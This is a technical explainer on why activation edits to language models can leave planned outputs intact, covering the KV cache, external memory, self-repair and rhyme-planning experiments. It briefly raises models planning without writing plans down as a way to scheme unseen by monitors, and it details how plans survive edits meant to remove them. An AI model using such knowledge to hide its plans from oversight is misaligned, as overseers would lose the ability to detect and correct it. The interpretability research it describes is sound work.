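# Why editing a language model's activations can leave its plans intact: state held in tokens, the key-value cache and external memory

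## How a transformer carries information between tokens, and what an activation edit is

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. For each token, the model computes a series of internal vectors, or lists of numbers, called activations. An activation edit changes some of these vectors while the model runs, without changing its trained weights. Researchers use these edits to find out which vectors cause which behaviour and to steer the model's behaviour. A model's plan for what it will write later can survive an edit, because the edit changes only some of the places that hold the information the plan depends on.

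In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave 14 open models the first line of a rhyming couplet, "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and let them write the second. A good completion would be "and hoped that dawn would end the night." They also ran the models on a version of the line ending in "fear" and used the vectors at its line break to replace those at the "fright" line break, at every layer. If the line break held the plan for the rhyme, the second line should now rhyme with "fear". Across five such pairs of lines, the second line rhymed with the swapped-in word in 67% of completions by Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. In each of the other 13 models, the rate was at most 7%.

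The word "fright" was still in the text, one or two tokens before the edit. This matters because of how a transformer carries information from one token to another.

### From tokens to the key-value cache

The models in question are transformers, which look up a fixed vector for each token, its embedding, and pass it through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-70B, for instance, has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each position in the text as having its own running vector, the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of the layers below. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer writes the negative of it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last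 position into a probability for each possible next token.

A layer has two parts. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time and has no access to the others. Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each head multiplies the residual vector at every position by learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The head then compares the query at the current position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

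$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{D}}\right), \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $D$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Another matrix maps $r_i$ back to the dimension of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream at position $i$. Queries and keys determine which positions a head takes information from, and values determine what information it takes. Elhage and colleagues point out that these are separate. At a position near the end of the second line, for example, a head could match the key at "fright" and bring over a value that encodes how the word sounds.

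Because the sum stops at $i$, information moves only forward through the text, so changing one token cannot alter the keys or values of earlier tokens.

A key or value can also carry information about more than its own token. During training, the prediction error at each token sends a correction back through the earlier keys and values that token drew on. In a text of $N$ tokens, an average position has about $N/2$ later positions that can draw on it, so training favours early computations that only become useful later. This is how a line break, which has little meaning of its own, can come to hold information about an upcoming rhyme.

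Once the model has computed a token's keys and values, later tokens do not change them, so the software that runs the model stores them in the key-value cache, or KV cache. In the first phase of generation, called prefill, the model processes the existing text, many tokens at once, and every attention layer writes a key and a value for each token into the cache. In the second phase, called decoding, the model produces one token per step. At each step, every attention layer compares the new token's query with all the cached keys and adds the new token's own key and value to the cache. The cache can take up a lot of memory. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of how serving systems manage the cache, gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model that stores roughly 320 KiB per token, or about 40 GiB for a prompt of 128K tokens.

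The residual vector that a model uses to choose a token is not carried over to the next decoding step. Suppose the model has written "and hoped that" and now picks "dawn", using the vector at the position of "that". The next step starts from the embedding of "dawn", which is the same in every text. It gets anything else it uses from earlier positions by attending to their keys and values. So a plan that was present in the vector at "that" can affect later words only through the token it helped to choose or through keys and values that the model computed from it.

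Some newer models store information about earlier tokens differently. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (Asadulaev, 2026) tests a faster decoding engine on Qwen3.5, a model family in which three out of four layers keep a fixed-size state, updated at every token, instead of one entry per token. This state carries a plan forward much as a cache does, but those layers have no separate entry for "fright" that a researcher could find and overwrite.

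### Patching, steering and ablation

Activation patching replaces an internal vector with the one from a run on a different input, as in the swap of "fear" for "fright". Because the new vector comes from a real run, a change in the output is evidence of what the vector contributes. If the second line now rhymes with "fear", the vector at that layer and position carried the rhyme. Ma and Rui call such a layer and position a "causally active planning site", shortened here to "planning site".

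Steering adds a chosen direction to the residual stream. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, write the basic operation as

$$h_l^* = h_l + c\, s_l$$

where $h_l$ is the activation at layer $l$, $s_l$ the steering vector and $c$ its strength. Researchers usually get the vector by subtraction. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, for example, take the average vector at the line break over lines that rhyme with "pain", subtract the average over lines that rhyme with "sick", and multiply the difference by 1.5. Adding the result to a "sick" line should push the couplet towards "pain".

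Ablation removes part of a model's activations, most simply by setting a component to zero. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) first break the activations into features, each of which ideally responds to a single concept, and then set the features for a planned word such as "accountant" to zero. A researcher can also remove a single direction $d$ of unit length from a vector $h$ and keep everything else, by subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along $d$, which leaves $h - (h \cdot d)\,d$.

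All three operations require the researcher to choose which layers and positions to edit and when the edit starts and stops, and these choices vary a lot in practice. Ordinary steering, as Belitsky and colleagues describe it, typically acts at one layer and has to continue at every decoding step to be effective, and the layer and strength are commonly chosen by grid search. Their own method, cache steering, adds vectors to one token's stored keys and values at all layers, once, between prefill and decoding. It does not edit the residual stream.

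| Edit | Layers | Positions | Start and stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching in the couplet case (Ma and Rui) | all together | the line break | once, in prefill |
| Steering a rhyme (Maar and colleagues) | the one with the largest effect | one token, such as the line break | only while the model processes that token |
| Ordinary steering (Belitsky and colleagues) | typically one | each new token | every decoding step |
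| Cache steering (Belitsky and colleagues) | all | one token at the end of the prompt | once, after prefill |

A claim that steering failed to change a plan therefore means little unless the reader knows all three choices. Even an edit made only once, at the line break, can have a lasting effect, because the keys and values that the model computes from the edited vector stay in the cache for the rest of the text.

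### What counts as a plan

Hanna and Ameisen argue that predicting a later word from a model's activations is not enough to show that the model has a plan. A model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on would pass that test, since its later outputs are predictable from almost anything, but nobody would call that planning. They care about the distinction partly because a model that can plan without writing the plan down could scheme without alerting the people or programs that monitor its text.

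So they set two conditions. The information has to cause the model to produce a specific word or concept at least two tokens later, which they call forward planning. It also has to shape the text before that word so that the word fits, which they call backward planning. In their example, a model that continues the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" has to write "an" first, and "an" is the right article only because "accountant" follows. If the information that produces "accountant" also produces "an", it meets both conditions.

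When a model writes "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may well represent Austin at the word "Texas", and ablating that representation may well stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so the goal has not influenced the words before it. The forward condition is therefore the weaker of the two conditions. The patching test for a planning site checks only the forward condition, because it scores only the rhyme, not the words leading up to it.

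Hanna and Ameisen refer to representations inside the network. Maar and colleagues call planning with such representations implicit. They call planning explicit when the plan is part of the model's output, as in a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Because a model can make an implicit plan explicit by writing it down, it makes sense to apply the two conditions to information wherever it is stored. Planning state is information, inside or outside the network, that causes a specific later output and shapes the text leading up to it.

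### Stored plans and plans computed again

A model can meet both conditions without keeping a finished plan anywhere. In the couplet, a stored plan would mean that the model works out at the line break that the next line should end in "night", saves that result in the line break's keys and values, and uses it for each later word. With re-derivation, the cache would hold only the word "fright" and the fact that the text is a couplet, and the model would work out the target again at each new token. Both rely on the cache and may produce the same line.

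Re-deriving a plan is easy to confuse with having no plan. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) contrasts planning with improvisation, in which the model chooses the rhyme only when it has to write it. A model that re-derives its plan already has a target rhyme at "dawn" and again at "end", and the target can influence each of those words. If a patch at the line break leaves the rhyme unchanged, the model could be improvising, re-deriving its plan, or using a finished plan stored at another position, such as "fright" itself.

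*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) gives an example that helps distinguish storage from re-derivation. A prompt contains a rule that an assistant may cancel an order only if its status is pending, and a field that gives the status as pending. After prefill, someone overwrites the keys and values of that field to match "shipped" and leaves all later cache entries unchanged. If the model derives its decision from the rule and the field when it answers, it should now refuse to cancel. If prefill already stored the conclusion "cancel" in the entries of later tokens, and the answer draws on those, the model still cancels the order. Li calls such stored conclusions notes.

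Removing a stored plan requires finding every copy. If the model re-derives the plan instead, the edit has to change the information the model uses to derive it, or stay active at every step where the model might compute the plan again. A model could also do both, and would then re-derive the plan after the stored copy was removed.

### The three carriers

A carrier is a place where planning state can persist from one step to the next. A language model has up to three carriers: tokens, the key-value cache and external memory.

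The token stream, or context, is the sequence of tokens the model uses to predict the next one. It includes the prompt, the text generated so far and anything returned by tools. Suppose someone asks for advice on moving house and the answer begins "There are three things to do first." Every later token can attend to the word "three", so the model will probably list three things, even though the residual vector that led to that word is not used after that step.

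The KV cache holds what the model has computed about those tokens, which can include information the text doesn't state. Suppose a user pastes in an invitation and a page of her diary with a clashing appointment, then asks whether she is free. By the end of her message, the cached keys and values may already encode the answer "no", although the word doesn't appear in what she pasted. As long as the weights and tokens stay the same, a provider can discard the cache and run prefill again to get the same vectors, apart from small rounding differences. Rerunning prefill does not restore any edits made to the old cache.

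External memory means the files, notes, databases and messages that an agent (a model that acts through software tools) writes and later reads back. An assistant that is arranging a holiday might save the line "book the train before the hotel". When a new session starts with an empty cache, the software places the saved line in the prompt, and the model can use the plan again. Agents reread a lot of text this way. Li describes agents that reread a system policy, a tool specification and retrieved documents on every turn, and treats a large user-memory document in the same way. The file influences the model only after its text becomes tokens, for which prefill computes new keys and values. If a researcher edited the earlier session's activations after it saved the note, the edit did not change the wording in the file.

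## Which later computations an edit can reach

An activation edit can affect only the computations that use the edited vector, directly or through other vectors. A transformer always computes in the same order, so a researcher can work out before an experiment which key-value cache entries an edit could change.

Write $h_p^{(l)}$ for the residual vector at position $p$ after layer $l$, and $h_p^{(0)}$ for the embedding of the token at that position. Each layer computes its keys and values from the vector that enters it:

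$$k_p^{(l+1)} = W_K^{(l+1)}\,N\!\left(h_p^{(l)}\right), \qquad v_p^{(l+1)} = W_V^{(l+1)}\,N\!\left(h_p^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $N$ is a normalisation step that rescales the vector, and $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices. (Most models also rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position, which makes no difference to the argument.)

Suppose a researcher changes $h_p^{(l)}$ and keeps every token the same. At position $p$, the keys and values change in layer $l+1$, which computes them from that vector, and in every layer above it. At later positions, the keys and values in layer $l+1$ stay the same because the input to that layer is unchanged. But attention in layer $l+1$ at those positions uses the changed key and value from position $p$, so the layer's output can change, and with it the keys and values from layer $l+2$ upwards. Nothing changes at earlier positions, because attention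 at each position uses only the keys and values from that position and those before it.

Take a model with 4 layers that has processed five tokens of the couplet: "of", "fright", a line break, "and", "hoped". A researcher edits the residual stream after layer 2 at the line break, which is position 3. The cache holds 20 key-value pairs, and the edit can change 4 of them:

| | "of" | "fright" | line break | "and" | "hoped" |
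|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | same | same | changed | changed | changed |
| Layer 3 | same | same | changed | same | same |
| Layer 2 | same | same | same | same | same |
| Layer 1 | same | same | same | same | same |

For a model with $L$ layers and a text of $T$ tokens, an edit after layer $l$ (below the last) at position $p$ can change at most

$$(L-l) + (T-p)(L-l-1)$$

pairs. This is an upper limit, since a later position may give the edited one almost no attention. In an 80-layer model, an edit after layer 40 leaves the entries of every later token unchanged in the first 41 layers. An edit after the last layer changes no cache entries at all. As *When Hidden States Drift* (2026), a paper on faster decoding, points out, there is no further layer whose keys and values would come from that vector. Such an edit can affect later text only through the token the model picks next.

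All the entries for "fright" stay the same, and editing every layer at the line break, as Ma and Rui did, would not change that.

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, checked the reach of an edit in Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 36 layers. They asked it to pick a whole number from 1 to 30. At the last position before the answer, they increased the activation of one neuron in the feed-forward part of layer 29, counting from 0. The edit changed the cached keys and values only in layers 30 to 35 at that position, which matched the derivation. The model's answer went from 17 to 15. Both answers start with the token "1", and the edit was no longer active when the model processed that token, so the different second digit came from the changed cache entries in those six layers. When Huang and Liu copied all of the affected entries from one run into the other, the rest of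 the answer switched as well.

Huang and Liu chose this prompt because it was the only one in their search where an edit changed the model's favoured answer. The model was also close to undecided before the edit, with about 60% on 17 and 40% on 15, which made its answer easier to change. With a different wording, the edit pushed the second digit in the same direction, but the model still answered 17. The experiment still shows that an edit can affect a choice the model makes after the edit has ended, even when the text in between is unchanged.

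### When the edit changes a token

The count above assumes that the tokens stay the same, but during generation the edit can change them by changing the probabilities from which the model picks its next token. Suppose the edit at the line break makes the model write "but" instead of "and". Position 4 then starts from a different embedding, so all four of its pairs can change, including those of layers 1 and 2. At position 5, the pairs of layers 2 to 4 can change even if the model still writes "hoped". Including the two pairs at the line break, 9 of the 20 pairs can change, or 10 if the fifth token also differs.

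A changed token acts like a new edit at the bottom of the network. It can affect every layer above it, and it stays in the text after the researcher switches the original edit off. This makes it hard to interpret comparisons in which each run generates its own text. If the edited model writes a different second line, the edit may have changed the planned rhyme, or it may have changed only one early word, and the model then generated a rhyme to fit. A researcher can separate the two by forcing the same tokens in both runs, so that only the cache can carry the difference.

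Steering at every decoding step reaches still more of the later computation. Each new token's vector already reflects the earlier edits, through the cache and the words they changed, and is then edited again. Belitsky and colleagues describe how these changes build up across layers and tokens until the model is "oversteered" and its text gets worse.

### Overwriting an entry after later tokens have used it

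In the cases so far, the researcher edits a vector while the model is still computing, so everything downstream reflects the change. Overwriting the cache afterwards doesn't update what the model has already computed. Suppose the 4-layer model has processed all five tokens, and a researcher then replaces the layer-3 key and value at the line break. This changes one of the 20 key-value pairs. The layer-4 pairs at the line break, "and" and "hoped" were computed from the old layer-3 pair and don't change, so they still reflect the old information. The next token can attend to both the new pair and these stale ones.

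The same thing happens when someone removes a whole passage from a cache. *KVEraser* (2026), which presents a method for doing this, distinguishes the entries before the passage, which remain valid, from those after it, which the model computed using the passage. Recomputing everything after the passage would fix the later entries but is slow for a long text, so people look for shortcuts.

Stale entries are a problem when removing a plan, because they may contain it. They matter less in the cache steering of Belitsky and colleagues, which edits the end of the prompt, so there are almost no later entries to go stale. The edited entries have also already passed through the layers, so the layers don't amplify a change to them.

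### What the text determines and what it doesn't

A provider can recompute a discarded cache because, without an edit, the weights and the tokens fully determine it. The token embeddings determine the keys and values of layer 1 and the vectors that enter layer 2, and so on up the network. The only randomness is in sampling tokens, and each sampled token becomes part of the text. A provider could also recompute the cache from saved residual vectors, because the vector that enters a layer determines that layer's key and value exactly, by the two equations above. Vectors saved halfway up the network, one for each position, are enough to recompute the cache for the layers above that point, but not for those below.

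The cache is mathematically redundant, but recomputing it may still change the model's wording when two tokens are close in probability, because computers round and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, ran three open models on school maths problems, once with a cache and once recomputing everything at each step. With 16-bit numbers, the two runs produced different text in every case, even when the model always picked the most probable token. None of the tokens changed when they used 32-bit numbers.

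Chodavarapu and Xu also tried to undo the difference by copying residual vectors from the run without a cache into the run with one. Patching a single layer recovered a median of less than 1% of the difference, and patching all layers at once increased it on average. They conclude that the difference is in the cache. The model computes keys and values from the residual vectors it has when it writes the cache entries, so changing a vector later does not rewrite entries that are already stored.

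When a model runs with an edit, its text alone no longer determines its key-value cache. In the number experiment, the two runs had produced the same text when they reached the second digit, but their caches differed, and so did the digits that followed. Rerunning prefill without the edit therefore erases its effect on the cache, and a plan that the edit had removed can come back. A serving system that stores caches for reuse could keep the edit's effect for longer.

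A model can store a plan in the cache and use that copy even though the cache is redundant. If the line break holds a stored rhyme, rerunning prefill puts it back there. The plan's return after recomputation is therefore no evidence that the model re-derives it at every token.

Even when information is redundant, the vector at the current token may not contain everything the model needs. The residual vectors of all positions at one layer determine whatever the model computes above that layer. If a researcher replaces all of them with vectors from another prompt, the model has to continue as it would have for that prompt, whether the plan was stored at one position, at ten, or nowhere. The swap therefore can't show where the plan is.

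### How an edit can miss a plan

Suppose an edit at the line break changes its target vector as intended, but the second line still rhymes with "fright". If the model does plan its rhymes, this could happen in several ways, which call for different follow-up experiments.

The plan may originate at a token before the edit. The word "fright" comes before the line break, so its keys and values are intact, and the model can use them to work out the rhyme again at "and" or "hoped". Editing the vectors at "fright" as well would test this. Huang and Liu give an example from conversations in which the model had already seen a number. Swapping the one neuron's activation at the answer position barely moved the model's next choice towards that of a conversation with a different number, while swapping the cached entries for the earlier number moved it most of the way. The two tests used different prompts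 and measures.

A parallel route may also carry a finished copy of the plan around the edit. In the 4-layer example, the edit after layer 2 leaves the line break's cache entries in layers 1 and 2 unchanged. If those entries already encode the rhyme, later tokens can still read it from the edited position. A copy could also sit at "fright" or at the comma after it. With two routes, the researcher may see an effect only by blocking both at once. Hybrid models have another route, a fixed-size state that runs alongside the cache. In *Positions Are Not Facts*, for example, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) hid old records from the attention layers of one such model, Qwen3.8-27B, which left the state in its other layers unchanged.

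The edit can also come too late, when later entries already contain the conclusion. This happens with the stale entries and with the stored "cancel" decision that Li calls a note. Zhou and colleagues found that models could still answer many questions about a record after the researchers hid it, but lost much of this ability once the later entries were rebuilt without it. The natural test here is also to rebuild, by making the edit, recomputing everything after it, and checking whether the plan is gone.

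Finally, the model may read its plan back from text, either in its chain of thought or in a file that an agent reloads. An edit made to the activations after the model wrote the plan changes neither text. To rule this out, the researcher has to change the text or keep the edit running while the model reads it.

An experiment can run into more than one of these problems. A researcher who finds that the source is upstream of the edit might overwrite the cached entries for "fright", then discover that the model had already stored the rhyme at the line break.

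### Self-repair

In all of these cases, the plan survives somewhere the edit did not reach, or comes back from there. An edit can also fail because of self-repair, in which later layers partly compensate for the edit while the model is still processing the same token.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how later layers respond when an earlier one is disabled. They used a model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about Honus Wagner's sport. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the model's original top answer. In one example, they disabled layer 18, and the attention in layer 20 contributed more. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. For edits in the middle of the network, these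 changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair after removing single attention heads, using ordinary text and models of several families and sizes. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token and sometimes more than made up for the loss. Possibly 30% of it came from the final normalisation step. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the residual vector, so the normalisation scales up everything that is left, and the correct token regains some of its score without any other component doing what the head did.

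Both papers describe components that change what they do after an edit. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler account, in which the compensating components do the same thing all along. They gave four models true and false statements to judge, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. Instead of just deleting that signal, they turned it down in steps, from its normal strength ($\lambda = 1$) through zero to its opposite ($\lambda = -1$), and measured the contribution $E_r$ of other components to the verdict:

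$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Ahmad and colleagues found roughly straight lines, whereas a backup that switches on when the signal disappears would show a flat line followed by a rise. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope opposes the signal in the intact model, so removing the signal also removes that opposition, which looks like repair. They chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for the rest of the network.

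This account is consistent with some results that seem to favour backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small, an older model with 144 heads. When the researchers removed heads one at a time, these eight ranked near the bottom in importance. They ranked near the top by how much each head's importance grew after the removal of the heads it backs up. In the equation above, a component whose two terms cancel at $\lambda = 1$ would also look useless until someone removed the signal. But Ahmad and colleagues' equation fitted only seven of the ten heads they tested in the same model, so it may not cover every case. Self-repair also occurs in larger models, as *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures partial compensation in models of up to 12 billion parameters.

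A researcher can test whether later layers are compensating for an edit by holding their outputs at the values from the unedited run and repeating the edit. If the edit now has a larger effect, the later layers were compensating. Later layers can also amplify an edit. Huang and Liu compared two changes to the output of one attention layer that had almost the same immediate effect on the second digit, but the final effect of one was about 4.5 times that of the other. When they held the feed-forward outputs of the last two layers fixed, the difference nearly vanished.

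These studies mostly measure the next token's score. They don't show whether compensation also restores planning information in the keys and values that later tokens read, so they aren't enough to explain how a rhyme survives an edit made several words earlier.

### Editing the wrong direction

An edit in the right place can also change the wrong part of the activation. A steering vector or a single neuron captures only part of a residual vector, and the model may use a different part for its plan. Huang and Liu compared prompts that asked for a number with prompts that asked for a random number. Copying the activation of their chosen neuron from one kind of prompt to the other moved the model's choices slightly away from the target. Copying the whole residual vector at the same layer and position closed 42% of the gap. The neuron could steer the model, but it carried little of what distinguished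 the two requests.

Swapping whole vectors is therefore a useful check when steering fails. If the swap redirects the output, the researcher was steering at the right position but in the wrong direction. If swapping the vectors at every layer of that position also fails, as in most of the models that Ma and Rui tested, a better direction there won't help.

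## Experiments that edit one position: where a planned rhyme is held

The vector at one token often contains information that helps a model predict tokens much later in the text. In 2024 Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine proposed two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes information for use at later tokens, even though it doesn't help predict the next one. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps it predict the next token, and the same information happens to be useful at later tokens.

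The couplet about fright could involve both breadcrumbs and pre-caching. At "fright", the model has to represent the word it has just read in order to continue, and a later token that needs a rhyme can use the same representation, which would make it a breadcrumb. At the line break, the next word is "and", and the sound of "fright" barely helps predict it. If a model works out a rhyme there, it is probably pre-caching it for the end of the line.

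Wu and colleagues distinguished pre-caching from breadcrumbs using myopic training, which prevents errors in predicting later tokens from adjusting the computation at earlier positions. The model then learns to compute at each position only what helps predict the next token, though later positions can still attend to the result. If a myopic model predicts text about as well as an ordinary one, breadcrumbs are enough to explain the ordinary model's performance. On an artificial task, ordinary models clearly pre-cached. On natural text, the results looked more like breadcrumbs, although pre-caching increased with model size.

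Ma and Rui give a rough idea of how far ahead such information normally extends. They used linear probes, small classifiers that take an activation vector $h$ and predict something about the text:

$$f(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Training a probe sets its matrix $W$ and vector $b$ and doesn't change the language model. Probes trained on general text to predict the token that the model would write $k$ places later became steadily less accurate with distance. At eight tokens, they did about as well as guessing from word frequencies alone. The rhyming word in a couplet comes about eight tokens after the line break, on average, yet a probe at the line break predicted it far better. So models don't seem to have information about distant words in general, but they do have information about a coming rhyme.

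### Edits to a rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The idea that a line break can hold a plan comes from a 2025 study of a closed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They analysed the model with a transcoder, an auxiliary network that reproduces the output of the feed-forward layers using features that are easier to interpret. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit".

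Maar and colleagues report that when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended on other rhymes such as "habit" much more often. The middle of the line changed too, with "His hunger was a powerful habit" replacing the comparison with a starving animal. Injecting a feature for "green" could make the model write that word instead of a rhyme, even though it didn't fit the line.

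According to *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), injecting a word at the line break made it appear in the new line in 70% of 25 poems, while the same intervention at other tokens had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated.

The line break may not be the only position that held the plan. Maar and colleagues point out that Lindsey and colleagues didn't analyse the activations at the last word of the first line. At "grab it", the model may represent only a sound, in which case a feature for the word "rabbit" would be the wrong one to edit there. Moving one edit from token to token tests whether that edit works elsewhere, but it can't rule out that another position carries the rhyme in a different form. Nobody outside Anthropic can check, because the weights are not public.

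### Steering one token in 23 open models

Maar and colleagues studied this question in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "light", and 105 first lines for each family, keeping 20 of those lines for testing. For each of 20 pairs of families, they computed a steering vector and added it at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. They then sampled 50 second lines for every test line.

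Steering the last word worked in every model. The new rhyme usually appeared about as often as a correct rhyme did without steering, except in two small base models that already rhymed poorly. Steering the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, and the effect was somewhat weaker than that of steering the last word.

Maar and colleagues conjecture that the effect is weaker because some information "flows around" the steered line break, directly from the last word to later tokens. In Gemma2 9B, they found two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, that attend only to the last word and the line break. On four couplets, they ran the model without steering but replaced these heads' outputs with those from a steered run. This recovered between 59% and 93% of steering's effect on the choice between the original continuation and the steered one. Heads like these can pick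 up the original rhyme from the last word even after an edit to the line break.

The other evidence comes from an experiment on Gemma3 27B that blocked attention to the last word, to the line break, or to both. The model rhymed badly when both were blocked but still planned well when only one was, although its lines led up to their rhymes best when both were available. This is what one would expect if information about the rhyme could travel by two routes, each mostly sufficient on its own.

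At the line break, these models may hold a sound more than a particular word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer the models between "light" and "night", which belong to the same rhyme family. The probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B, less than they could achieve between families. If the line break already held "night" as a finished choice, replacing it should have been easier. But they had only a handful of suitable lines for computing the steering vectors, so the vectors may just have been poor.

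### Information that is there but that the model does not use

Surprisingly, a model can encode the rhyme at the line break without using it. Ma and Rui trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word from the vector at one position, and tested them on 200 more. Probes at the rhyme word "fright" did well, as expected, because that word determines the rhyme. Probes at the line break also did well, and much better than probes at the tokens that follow it.

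The advantage of the line break over the first token of the second line grew with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, only the largest models showed a clear advantage. Judging by the probes alone, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B would seem to store their rhymes at the line break.

Patching gives a different answer. The table sets the all-layer patch at the line break beside the same patch at the rhyme word, and gives the share of second lines that took the new rhyme:

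| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

The patch itself works, since it redirects the rhyme when Ma and Rui apply it one or two tokens earlier. Replacing the vector at the rhyme word with zeros, or with a vector from a sentence about the weather, almost never produced the target rhyme, so the redirection isn't just the result of disturbing the model. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B still take the rhyme from "fright", whatever the line break contains.

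Ma and Rui suggest that the information may accumulate at the line break passively. If the line break attends strongly to the word before it, it will take in some of what that word represents, whether or not anything later uses it. A probe can detect this information, but it doesn't show whether a later attention head uses it.

A probe could therefore mislead someone trying to remove a plan. In Llama-3.1-70B, it would detect the planned rhyme at the line break, but even if an edit there replaced everything the probe had detected, the couplet would still rhyme with "fright".

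### The handoff in Gemma-3-27B

Gemma-3-27B does use its line break, but only from about layer 30. Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time and found that patching the rhyme word was highly effective in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. At the same depth, patches at the line break began to work, and they peaked at layer 33, where 63% of the second lines took the new rhyme. Ma and Rui call this change a handoff. Patching the rhyme word "fright" above layer 30 has little effect because the model has already copied the rhyme to the line break, and later tokens get it from there.

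The rate at layer 33 varied from 40% to 90% across the five pairs of lines, with 20 samples per pair. The 95% interval for the average is wide, from 48% to 78%, but the interval for the line break in every other model stays at or below 21%, even at that model's best layer. The handoff also appeared in a test that used steering vectors instead of patches, with more lines and ten rhyme families.

To find out how the rhyme gets from one token to the other, Ma and Rui ranked the attention heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attend from the line break to the rhyme word. Three heads each put about 95% or more of their attention on that word. Replacing the output of any single head at the line break had no measurable effect, and replacing the top three together had almost none. Replacing the top five raised the share of new rhymes to 46%. The heads may carry overlapping copies of the rhyme,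 so the old rhyme gets through as long as some of the heads are intact.

The replacement outputs in this test came from a complete run on the other line, so they could include differences that reached the line break by other paths, such as through the comma. Path patching rules out those other paths. Ma and Rui first ran the original line with only the vector at the rhyme word replaced, and recorded each head's output at the line break. They then ran the original line again, replacing only the heads' outputs there with the recorded ones. Any effect on the second line must therefore have passed from the rhyme word through those heads to the line break. The five heads produced the new rhyme in 57% of completions, about 90% of the rate achieved by replacing the whole vector at the best layer. Randomly chosen heads never produced it, and neither did the feed-forward layers in a separate test.

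The route is quite well established for these five pairs, but it is less clear why about a third of the completions don't follow the patch. Patching all layers at the line break gives 67%, barely more than the best single layer, so the line break's own lower-layer entries can't explain much of the shortfall. Some of it is probably ordinary failure to rhyme, since even the patch at the rhyme word reaches only 85%. The rest may come from "fright" itself, as Maar and colleagues conjecture. Ma and Rui's steering vectors, which are 1.5 times the average difference between two rhyme families, reached 85% to 95% at the line break. A stronger edit may outweigh the information coming from the rhyme word, or the five pairs may have been unusually difficult.

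The blocking experiment by Maar and colleagues in the same model complicates the handoff account a little. After the handoff, patching the word has little effect, which suggests that the model no longer relies on it. Yet the model still rhymed when it could not attend to the line break. The word may therefore serve as a fallback, because a head that can't attend to the line break has to give more weight to the remaining tokens, which include "fright".

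### How early the rhyme affects the line

All of these results concern the last word of the couplet. The two groups that tested whether the rhyme also shapes the words before it came to different conclusions.

Maar and colleagues took second lines that the models had written, removed the last word and the entire first line, and had the same model finish them. One such line was "And stood for years, enduring every", which originally ended in "trick" to rhyme with "brick". If the remaining words already led toward that rhyme, the model should tend to pick a word in "-ick" even though "brick" is no longer in its input. All the models chose words from the original rhyme family more often than chance. When a line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme family, the models chose words from that family at nearly the same rate. The steered and unsteered lines had followed the same kinds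 of first lines, so the subject of the poem can't easily explain this.

Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found little evidence that the words before a planned rhyme adapt to it. At the end of the first line, they reversed the features for the original rhyme and amplified those for a new one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of around 60% for the largest. To test whether the words in between had adapted, they removed the last word from both the steered line and the original line, gave each to the model, and kept steering towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often from both lines, so the words written under steering had not made it easier to reach.

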